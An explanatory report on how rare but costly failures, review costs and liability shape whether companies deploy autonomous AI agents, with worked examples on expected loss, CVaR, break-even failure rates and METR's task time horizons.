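# How the cost of rare failures and the demand for reliability limit the deployment of autonomous AI agents

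## Rare costly failures and the decision to deploy an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. A customer-service agent, for example, might read a complaint, look up the order, work out that the shop owes a refund and send the money. Companies use agents to save labour, and a good agent gets most of its tasks right. But if an agent occasionally does great damage, the company using it has to decide whether to pay to make it safer, hold it back, or release it anyway.

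The decision to deploy an agent may involve a developer, which builds and supplies the AI model or agent, and a deployer, which uses the agent in its own operations or services. One company can be both. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly distinguishes a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, points out that developers often don't know how a customer will use their system, and that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never saw.

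Unlike ordinary automation, an agent picks its own steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent by its capacity to decide what actions to take in pursuit of its goals. Its possible mistakes therefore include any action its tools permit. For example, a refund agent with write access to the customer database can damage the database, even though no refund requires doing so.

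An agent operates unattended when its actions take effect without a person checking them first. In reviewed operation, a person or a separate check must approve an action before it takes effect. Someone who reads the agent's log the next morning is supervising it in a sense, but too late to stop a payment it has already made.

### The same success rate, very different losses

Suppose two hypothetical agents update customer records. Each completes 950 tasks out of 1,000, and each completed task saves the deployer 5 dollars of clerical work. When the first agent fails, it stops and asks a clerk, whose time to fix the problem costs 2 dollars. When the second fails, it deletes records, which cost 400 dollars to restore each time. A test that only counts successes would give the two agents the same score, but per 1,000 tasks the first earns its deployer 4,650 dollars and the second loses 15,250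 dollars.

A deployer would probably notice within a day how the second agent fails. So suppose the developer improves it so that it stops and asks in 49 of its 50 failures. In the remaining failure, which happens once in 1,000 tasks, it deletes something important, and the damage costs $10,000 to repair.

| Agent (US dollars per 1,000 tasks) | Saved by 950 successes | Cost of 50 failures | Net |
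|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | 4,750 | 100 | +4,650 |
| Deletes records at every failure | 4,750 | 20,000 | −15,250 |
| Asks 49 times, deletes once | 4,750 | 10,098 | −5,348 |

The improved agent does no serious harm in 999 of 1,000 tasks but still loses money. Its one deletion is a tail failure, meaning one that is rare but so costly that it accounts for much of the total loss.

A success rate also leaves out other aspects of reliability. This report follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when a tool breaks or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence tracks how often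 it is right. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how limited the harm is when the agent fails.

Two agents that fail equally often illustrate their argument for measuring these separately from accuracy. If one always fails on the same identifiable tasks, the deployer can route those tasks to a person, but if the other fails on a different set each time it runs, the deployer can't tell which tasks to route. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the problem with an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in 1 per cent. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to a deployer's accounts as much as to a leaderboard.

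### Expected loss and CVaR

The usual way to put a price on failure is expected loss: multiply each failure's probability by its cost and add up the results.

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i \, d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of failure $i$ on a given task and $d_i$ is the damage it does. For the improved agent, the expected damage is 0.049 × 2 for the questions plus 0.001 × 10,000 for the deletion, or about 10.10 dollars per task. The agent saves 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 dollars per task. The break-even failure rate is the probability of a tail failure at which the expected damage equals the savings, and this agent's rate is well above it.

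Expected loss is a good guide for a deployer with large financial reserves and a great many tasks. Over ten million tasks, the deployer's average loss per task will be fairly close to the expected loss, unless many agents fail together because they share a model or a faulty update. Expected loss is a poor guide for a small firm that a single deletion could bankrupt, since the firm may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

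Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to multiplying probability by harm. The product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, which they thought were "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to define risk as a full list of what can go wrong, how likely each thing is, and how bad it would be. A deployer should want that list, but to compare agents and set limits it also needs a number that is sensitive to the worst outcomes on it.

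Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance, also called expected shortfall. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes it in plain terms as the average loss in a given worst percentage of cases. Sorting recorded losses and averaging the worst ones gives an estimate.

Suppose a deployer writes down what its agent's failures cost in each of 20 weeks, in hundreds of dollars, and sorts the list:

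0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 30, 150

Losses over the 20 weeks total 200, so the average weekly loss is 10. The worst 10 per cent of weeks are the two with losses of 30 and 150, so the CVaR at that level is their average, (30 + 150) ÷ 2 = 90. For the worst 5 per cent, it is 150, the loss in the single worst week. A second deployer that loses exactly 10 every week also has an average loss of 10, and its CVaR is 10 at any level. The two deployers have the same expected loss, but the first has nine times the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of weeks.

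*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines an older measure, value at risk (VaR), as the lowest amount that losses will stay within at a chosen probability, commonly 90, 95 or 99 per cent. In the list above, 18 of the 20 weeks cost 6 or less, so the 90 per cent VaR is 6. If the worst week cost 1,500 instead of 150, the VaR would still be 6, because it depends on where the tail begins and not on how large the losses in the tail are. The CVaR would rise from 90 to 765, which makes it the more useful measure for tail failures.

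CVaR has an obvious weakness in this setting because it rests on very little data. In the example, the 5 per cent figure comes from a single week. A deployer whose agent has not yet had a disaster will correctly calculate a reassuringly low CVaR from the data it has.

### The deployer's four choices

A deployer can let this kind of agent work unattended, review its work, give it a narrower task, or not deploy it.

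These are choices about how to use an agent, and they do not follow automatically from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They describe five roles a user can take, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop, and show how the same agent could work at any of the five levels. The observer's agent is in unattended operation. One level below, the user is an approver who signs off on consequential actions, so the agent is under review for those actions and unattended for the rest.

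That mixture is probably what most deployers want. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, argue that an organisation rarely needs an agent to work wholly unattended, and they turn the choice into an optimisation problem: among the available rules for when a person steps in, find the cheapest one that meets a required level of reliability. In the simplest rule, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence, and the deployer accepts confident cases and sends the others to a reviewer. The reliability of agent and reviewer together is then

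$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the deployer accepts unchecked, $a$ is the agent's success rate on those cases, and $a_h$ is the success rate on the cases that go to review.

In an invented example, an agent is right on 80 of 100 cases. The deployer accepts the 60 most confident answers, of which 57 are right, and a reviewer gets 38 of the other 40 right, for a total of 95 correct. A second agent is also right on 80 of 100 cases, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so only 48 of its 60 accepted answers are right. With the reviewer's 38, the total is 86. To reach 95 with the second agent, the deployer would have to send every case to the reviewer.

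This formula counts all failures alike, which is the problem the two record-keeping agents illustrated. Chatrath and colleagues therefore add an optional constraint on the size of losses and suggest CVaR as one possible measure. A deployer seems to have little reason to omit this constraint for an agent that can delete records or move money.

How much to review also depends on what errors do once they are loose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a small model of this. Let $a$ now stand for the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c_r$ for the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ for the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ for how strongly errors feed into later unreviewed actions. The cost per action comes to

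$$(1-a)\,c_r + a\,h\,(1+\beta a)$$

If $h$ is above $c_r$, the deployer should review everything. If $h$ is lower and errors do not spread, it should review nothing. If $h$ is lower but errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can cost the least. Suppose a review costs 2 dollars, the expected harm is 1 dollar and $\beta$ is 1. Reviewing everything or nothing then costs 2 dollars per action, while reviewing half costs 1.75. However, the model uses average harm, so it obscures the risk of rare disasters, as any expected value does.

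Narrowing the agent's task directly limits the damage a failure can do. A deployer can remove a refund agent's write access to the database, cap refunds at 50 dollars, or confine the agent to one kind of complaint. Singapore's technology regulator similarly recommends choosing suitable uses, limiting the agent's autonomy, restricting it to approved services, and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions such as payments, according to Fintech News Singapore. However, a narrower agent does less of the work that made it attractive.

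In the scheme of Chatrath and colleagues, sometimes no available rule for human involvement is good enough, because none meets both the reliability target and the loss limit. NIST advises that when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage the risk.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

An error rate too high for unattended work can be tolerable when the agent assists a person who checks its output. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to write a reply to a customer and two minutes to check a draft. Writing 100 replies takes 1,000 minutes. If an agent drafts all 100 and gets 90 right, the clerk spends 200 minutes checking the drafts and 100 minutes rewriting the bad ones, for a total of 300. Even if half the drafts were wrong, the clerk would need only 700 minutes.

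When a clerk reviews an agent's drafts, a bad one takes ten minutes to rewrite. Without the clerk, it goes to the customer, and the company has to deal with the customer's response or with whatever the draft wrongly promised. Rabanser and colleagues call these two settings augmentation and automation. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They credit human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite imperfect reliability.

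All of this assumes that checking takes much less time than doing the work, and that the clerk really checks. If verifying a draft took ten minutes, the agent would save nothing. And a clerk who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may approve the next one without reading it, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a rational response as much as a lapse, because a quick skim looks like a sensible use of time when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also notes that a company's capacity for review does not grow because its agents produce more. On some tasks, a person makes the result worse. Feng and colleagues give the example of information so complex that the user cannot follow it and introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

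### What decides the choice

The decision to deploy an agent depends mostly on how often it fails, what a failure costs, what it costs to check the agent's work (the verification cost), and how much of the loss falls on the deployer (the liability share). The first two determine the expected loss and the tail of the loss distribution. The verification cost determines whether review is worth paying for, and it can make an agent uneconomic even when review would catch every error. The liability share can reverse the decision that the other three would support. The agent that deletes something important once in 1,000 tasks saves 4.75 dollars per task and causes losses of about 10.10, so a deployer that bore the whole loss would not run it unattended. But if the deployer pays only a fifth of the 10,000 dollars that each deletion costs, and its customers absorb the rest, its own expected loss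 falls to about 2.10 dollars per task. It then makes a profit of 2.65 dollars per task while its customers lose 8, and it has no financial reason to stop unless customers, courts or insurers shift those losses back to it.

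## The failure rate at which an agent stops paying

A tail failure is tolerable if the agent earns enough between failures to pay for it. For a single task, let $s$ be what the deployer saves by using the agent instead of a person, and $e$ the extra cost of the agent's ordinary errors, such as a wrong amount that a clerk has to correct. Let $p$ be the probability that the task ends in a tail failure, and $D$ the cost of that failure. Unattended operation pays when the net saving is greater than the expected damage:

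$$s - e > pD$$

Dividing both sides by $D$ gives the break-even failure rate:

$$p^* = \frac{s - e}{D}$$

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a broader condition, in which the expected benefit must exceed the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The simpler formula leaves out insurance and assumes that the deployer pays all of $D$. If the deployer pays only part of $D$, its own break-even failure rate is higher.

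### The refund agent

A hypothetical agent reads complaints and pays refunds. Compared with a clerk, it saves $4.50 per ticket but makes ordinary errors that cost $0.20 more, for a net saving of $4.30. On rare occasions it also corrupts the payment records, which costs $100,000 each time. The agent breaks even if this happens at a rate of 4.30 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000043, or about once in 23,000 tickets. At once in 10,000, it would cost an average of $5.70 more per ticket than the clerk.

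Eliminating the ordinary errors would raise the break-even rate only slightly, from one in 23,000 to one in 22,000. Restricting the agent's access so that the worst failure costs 10,000 dollars would raise it to one in 2,300.

Business cases for agents can miss this because they price only ordinary errors. A worked case in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) starts from gross savings of about 1.69 million euros a year and deducts 20 per cent for supervision and 6 per cent for errors, leaving about 1.25 million. The 6 per cent assumes that 3 per cent of the agents' actions are wrong and that each wrong action costs twice as much as the human work it replaced. A single loss of 1.25 million euros would cancel the year's savings, but the calculation does not allow for a mistake that expensive.

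In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) used company filings and injury data to price the failures of simulated delivery robots more fully. All seven navigation systems lost money over 100 simulated deliveries each. The most successful system met the service standard on 70 per cent of runs but lost 28.40 dollars a run. Its pedestrian injuries alone cost 14.38 dollars a run. The system with the smallest loss, 15.75 dollars a run, barely moved and never met the standard. These robots failed too often for their failures to count as tail failures, but the ranking shows that task success can be a poor predictor of profit.

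### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the deployer pays a reviewer 1.50 dollars a ticket, and the reviewer stops 90 per cent of tail failures. Both figures are assumptions, and real reviewers may cost more or miss more. With review, the agent earns 2.80 dollars a ticket before the cost of tail failures, and a tenth of those failures get through. Its net value per ticket is $4.30 - 100{,}000p$ unattended and $2.80 - 10{,}000p$ with review, which divides the range of $p$ into three zones.

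| Tail-failure rate | Best choice | Example rate | Net per ticket, unattended (dollars) | Net per ticket, reviewed (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0000167 | Unattended | 1 in 100,000 | +3.30 | +2.70 |
| 0.0000167 to 0.00028 | Reviewed | 1 in 40,000 | +1.80 | +2.55 |
| 0.0000167 to 0.00028 | Reviewed | 1 in 10,000 | −5.70 | +1.80 |
| Above 0.00028 | No deployment | 1 in 2,000 | −45.70 | −2.20 |

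The reviewed zone starts at one failure in 60,000 tickets, where the 1.50 dollars spent on reviewing each ticket equals the expected damage it prevents. It ends at about one in 3,600, where the failures the reviewer misses cost the remaining 2.80 dollars per ticket. The break-even rate without review, one in 23,000, lies inside this zone, so between one in 60,000 and one in 23,000 the agent would make money unattended but makes more with a reviewer.

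In general, if review costs $v$ a task and stops a share $g$ of tail failures, the boundaries are

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{v}{gD}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{s - e - v}{(1-g)D}$$

The reviewed zone exists only if $v$ is less than $g(s-e)$, which is 3.87 dollars here. If review cost 4.00 dollars a ticket, it would never be the best choice, and the deployer would switch directly from unattended operation to no deployment when the failure rate reached one in 23,000.

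The boundaries are sharp because the damage from each ticket doesn't depend on the others. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest, as in the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In its low-stakes example, where the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy reviews about a fifth of actions.

All the refund agent's figures also assume that clerks never corrupt the records, which understates the benefit of replacing them. If clerks corrupt the records at a rate $h$, replacing them avoids $hD$ of damage per ticket, and the break-even rate rises to $p^* + h$. Suppose clerks do it once in 50,000 tickets. The agent then saves another 2 dollars a ticket, its break-even rate rises to about one in 16,000, and the upper boundary for reviewed operation rises from one in 3,600 to about one in 2,100. The lower boundary stays at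 one in 60,000, because clerks' errors don't affect whether a reviewer is worth 1.50 dollars. Human error therefore strengthens the case for deploying an agent, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unreviewed.

### Failure, harm and severity

With a reviewer in place, an agent's failure no longer always becomes a loss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two events:

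$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level $A$, which runs from 0 to 1, and $E[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of the harm. For a refund agent that fails once in 10,000 tickets, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is 1 when the agent runs unattended and 0.1 with the reviewer, so the reviewer reduces the expected loss from 10 dollars a ticket to 1 dollar.

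Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 per cent of them, and a harmful failure costs 50,000 dollars on average. If 85 per cent of failures go through unchecked, the lender loses 1.275 million dollars a month. If reviewers cut that share to 15 per cent, it loses 225,000 dollars. If the review costs 100,000 dollars a month, the lender is 950,000 dollars a month better off without changing the model.

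The decomposition follows from basic probability under three assumptions: only failures cause harm, failures that cause no harm cost nothing, and the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. It is an identity that holds for anything meeting these assumptions, not a finding about AI. A second theorem makes the middle term easier to measure by showing that, if every executed failure does harm, the term equals the probability that a failed output is executed. That probability depends on things a deployer can test, such as how fast staff notice a fault and whether they can override it.

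The third assumption is the weakest because, as Srivastava and Sah point out, a company might test a highly automated system harder, or such a system might handle more cases and so meet more odd ones. They also conclude that high automation shifts the best use of a safety budget away from improving the model and towards oversight. This conclusion depends on their further assumption of diminishing returns, under which the first dollars spent on oversight achieve the most. The product formula alone doesn't imply it, since a one-point cut in the middle term is worth $P(F) \times E[S \mid H]$ however high that term already is.

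None of this has been validated empirically. Srivastava and Sah leave that to future work and estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems, with experts classifying the level of automation. It would also need a count of all the deployments the incidents were drawn from, because a failure rate can't be calculated from incidents alone.

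Srivastava and Sah's one real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty software in 2012 and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. They assume a middle term of 0.9 and a maximum exposure of 500 million dollars, set the product of these and the failure probability equal to the actual loss, and get a probability of 98 per cent. This treats one disaster as the average outcome, so the 98 per cent isn't evidence of how often such deployments fail.

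### When the average cost is misleading

The refund agent's $D$ is a single number, but tail failures vary in cost. Suppose that 99 in 100 cost 10,000 dollars and the other costs 9.01 million. The average is still 100,000 dollars, so the break-even rate is one in 23,000. But a deployer that has seen 20 tail failures has an 82 per cent chance of having seen only 10,000-dollar failures. It would then estimate $D$ at 10,000 dollars and its break-even rate at one in 2,300. If its agent fails once in 10,000 tickets, it will think it makes 3.30 dollars a ticket when it loses 5.70 on average.

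Severity is heavy-tailed when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to be negligible in the average. A common way to model this is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(S > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge m$$

where $m$ is the smallest loss and a lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. For $\alpha$ above 1, the average loss is $\alpha m/(\alpha - 1)$. With $m$ at 9,091 dollars and $\alpha$ at 1.1, the average is 100,000, although about 93 per cent of failures cost less than that. If $\alpha$ is really 1.05, the average is about 191,000 and the break-even rate falls to one in 44,000. At 1 or below, the formula has no finite average at all, though the losses of a real firm have some ceiling. Telling 1.1 from 1.05 with reasonable confidence would take nearly 2,000 tail failures, which is far more than any deployer would want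 to collect.

When losses from failures are heavy-tailed, a break-even failure rate calculated from past losses is probably too high. A hard limit on the damage, such as a cap on what the agent can pay out or delete, seems a better basis for the calculation than a longer record of small failures.

### CVaR, loss limits and ruin

Even a deployer that knows the true average may be wrong to rely on it. Suppose a firm runs the refund agent unattended on a million tickets a year, with one tail failure per 100,000 tickets and the same mix of small and very large failures. It expects ten failures a year and an average profit of 3.3 million dollars. But it has only 2 million dollars in reserve and pays out its profits each year, so one large failure would bankrupt it. The chance of such a failure is about 9.5 per cent in any year and 39 per cent over five years.

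The break-even calculation implies that this firm should not pay for review. Review would lower its average profit by 600,000 dollars a year, but would also cut its yearly chance of ruin to about 1 per cent. An owner who wants the firm to survive would probably pay for it, but one who isn't liable for the firm's debts might not, since creditors and customers would bear the rest of the loss.

The probability of ruin is the right measure when one failure, or one bad year, could close the firm. CVaR suits a firm that would survive a bad year but find it expensive, because it must hold spare capital or borrow on poor terms. The firm should calculate CVaR over a year, not per ticket. When fewer than 5 per cent of tickets cause any loss, the 95 per cent CVaR per ticket is 20 times the expected loss and adds no information. Over a year, the unattended agent has an expected loss of 1 million dollars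 and a CVaR, for the worst 5 per cent of years, of about 10 million. Review reduces the CVaR to about 1.8 million.

Xu and colleagues put CVaR into the deployment condition itself. In their version, a deployment is viable if its value to the buyer, $W$, covers

$$E[Y] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}(Y) + K + c_{\text{admin}}$$

where $Y$ is the loss, $K$ the cost of controls, $c_{\text{admin}}$ the cost of administration, and $\lambda$ the price of holding capital against bad outcomes. In their synthetic data, every deployment is viable without controls when $\lambda$ is 0, but only 51.5 per cent are when it is 1. Choosing the best control for each case raises that to 67.5 per cent. The figures come from a simulation, so they are evidence about the direction of the effect and not its size.

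A large volume of tickets protects a deployer only if failures are independent. Xu and colleagues also model a common shock, such as a bad model update, that hits every agent at once with probability $q$. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

$$q(1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{shock}} - \mu_{\text{normal}})^2$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are the average losses with and without the shock. If a bad update has a 1 per cent chance of raising the average loss from 1 dollar a ticket to 101, the standard deviation stays at about 10 dollars a ticket, however many tickets the firm handles.

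Volume can also push losses past what a firm will accept, even though the break-even rate is the same at any volume. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) works through a synthetic refund system that saves 4 dollars a case. One per cent of its actions are unsafe, and each one that gets through costs 200 dollars. The break-even rate is 2 per cent, so the system is profitable even without controls. At 1,644 cases a day, it would lose about 1.2 million dollars a year to unsafe refunds and still earn about 1.2 million after those losses. But the losses would be four times the 300,000 dollars a year that the firm in the example is willing to lose.

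To stay within a loss limit $B$, the firm must stop at least this share of unsafe actions:

$$d_{\min} = 1 - \frac{B}{NqD}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions a year and $q$ now stands for the unsafe share. The answer is 75 per cent, but the firm's reviewers can check only 600 cases a day and miss 15 per cent of the unsafe ones they see, so they stop just 31 per cent. A pilot at 300 cases a day would have met the limit with no controls, and so would have given no warning. The most profitable design, automated checks that pass suspicious cases to a person, earns about 2 million dollars a year but still exceeds the limit by 11 per cent. Cutting volume to 1,400 cases a day meets it, at a cost of about 300,000 dollars in profit. Srivastava's limit applies to the expected loss, so it doesn't guard against one enormous failure. He mentions CVaR as a possible extension, and his thresholds still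 need testing in real companies.

Ang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) that companies already judge agents by their worst cases. They think a better average won't persuade anyone as long as a catastrophe remains plausible, because an agent's benefits build up slowly over many successes, while its failures are abrupt and hard to reverse. They support this with research on how people overweight losses, not with data on deployers. If overweighting losses explains the caution, then it is a bias, and companies are passing up profitable agents. But a firm with $2 million in reserve has good reason to be cautious about a possible $9 million loss, even without any bias.

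### When one bad step spoils the product

So far, the saving $s$ has been fixed. In a process with several steps, it depends on how well the other steps go. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled this and named the model after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He defined a worker's quality at step $i$, $q_i$, as the share of the product's full value that survives that step on average. Leaving out capital, expected output is

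$$E(y) = nB \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $B$ is output per worker when every step goes perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, an improvement at one step is worth more when the others are good. Take a five-step service worth 100 dollars if everything goes right, and replace an agent that gets its step right 95 per cent of the time with one that manages 99 per cent. If the other four steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the better agent adds 1.64 dollars. If they each succeed 99 per cent of the time, it adds 3.84.

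In Kremer's model, firms whose other workers are good therefore bid the most for another good one. By the same logic, a well-run company should pay more for a reliable agent than a sloppy company would. Kremer also found that when steps happen in sequence and a mistake destroys the work so far, the most reliable workers belong at the end, because later mistakes destroy more work. He gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands.

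In the O-ring model, a bad step can at worst make the product worthless, so the model doesn't cover tail failures like the refund agent's, which can do 100,000 dollars of damage on a ticket that saves 4.50 dollars. Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent and that firms care only about averages. His model explains why reliability raises the saving, but an estimate also has to include the cost of tail failures.

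In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) extend the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, some of which a machine can take over. They find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may need to automate several tasks together or none. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, through a "focus" effect: the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

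The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the mechanics. A worker with $h$ hours and productivity $a$ achieves quality $ah/n$ on each of $n$ tasks. If machines of quality $\theta$ take over $k$ of them, output rises when

$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k} > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

With five tasks and one machine, the machine needs only about 41 per cent of the worker's original quality on that task. This low threshold favours deploying unreliable agents, but it depends on quality rising in proportion to time. If quality is the chance of getting a step right, it can't exceed 1, so a worker who already gets each of the five steps right 98 per cent of the time has little to gain from focusing on fewer steps. The machine would then need to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time.

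The finding about automating tasks together probably matters more for deployers. If an agent handles the middle step of a refund and a clerk handles the rest, the clerk still has to read the ticket, pass it over and pick it up again. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) has a model in which automating a step is more valuable when AI can also do the adjacent steps, so better AI brings gains only once its quality passes a threshold. A developer could therefore make an agent noticeably more reliable and see no new deployments, then see many after a further small improvement.

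## How often agents fail on long and repeated tasks

An agent's error rate at each step can look low while its failure rate over a whole task is high. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and a task needs 20 correct steps. The chance of finishing the task correctly is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

With 100 steps, the chance of finishing the task drops to 13 per cent. To finish 99 per cent of 20-step tasks, the agent could get only about one step in 2,000 wrong.

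This arithmetic often overstates failure, because agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run the program, read the error message and try again. If it fixes three quarters of its mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent a step, and it finishes about 90 per cent of 20-step tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each fix reveals new problems. Hardly anyone does such work without making mistakes, so success depends mostly on recovering from them.

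Mistakes also tend to cluster, whereas the arithmetic treats them as independent. If an agent misreads one request in 50 and gets every step of that task wrong, and does the other 49 perfectly, its error rate per step is still 2 per cent, but it completes 98 per cent of its tasks correctly.

Repair helps much less when the agent gets no sign of its mistake or can't undo it. A refund of the wrong amount produces no error message, and the money has already been sent. So the simple calculation is probably more misleading for an agent that writes code than for one that sends payments.

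### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's failures on long tasks might follow a simple rule. For each minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing beyond recovery. This is a constant-hazard model, and it works like radioactive decay. If $H_{50}$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

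$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/H_{50}}$$

The longest task it can complete with probability $p$ is then

$$H_p = H_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This comes to about 32 per cent of $H_{50}$ for 80 per cent success and about 1.5 per cent for 99 per cent success. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of 77-minute tasks, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about three and a half minutes.

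The hazard rate already allows for repair because it counts only the failures from which the agent doesn't recover. In this model, when failure is rare, its probability is nearly proportional to the length of the task, so a deployer who halves the agent's task roughly halves its chance of failure. This helps if a person does the other half or if a check between the halves catches mistakes, but not if the agent simply does both halves in a row.

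The model's weak point is that it assumes all tasks of the same length are equally hard. An agent may do some two-hour tasks routinely and be unable to do others, and averaging over them can hide this.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a curve to the results:

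$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$H_p = H_{50}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with as little background on the task as a new hire, and someone familiar with the project would often be quicker.

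METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. METR first estimated it at about seven months, in March 2025, and in January 2026 estimated 4.3 months for progress since 2023.

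If that working week is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, the formulas give the horizons at higher success rates. The values of $\beta$ in this table are assumed.

| Curve | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 40 hours | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes |
| METR's formula, β = 1 | 40 hours | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| METR's formula, β = 0.7 | 40 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.4 minutes |

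The 80 per cent horizons differ by a little more than a factor of two, and the 99 per cent horizons by a factor of ten. METR publishes 80 per cent horizons but not 99 per cent ones. It says an accurate 99 per cent figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if two of 100 short tasks had faulty scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98 per cent. The 99 per cent column is therefore extrapolated from a curve that METR fitted mostly to less reliable performance.

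The shape of that curve is also uncertain in the range that matters here. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Two of the three 99 per cent horizons in the table fall inside that range, and the other is just above it. If a 3-minute task and a 24-minute task are about equally hard for an agent, a tiny change in its success rate could move its 99 per cent horizon from one length to the other.

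Estimates of how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through METR's calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore much better supported than any single horizon, which is a problem for deployers because they need to know what an agent can do today.

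### What the horizon leaves out

Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Models did much worse on some of these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

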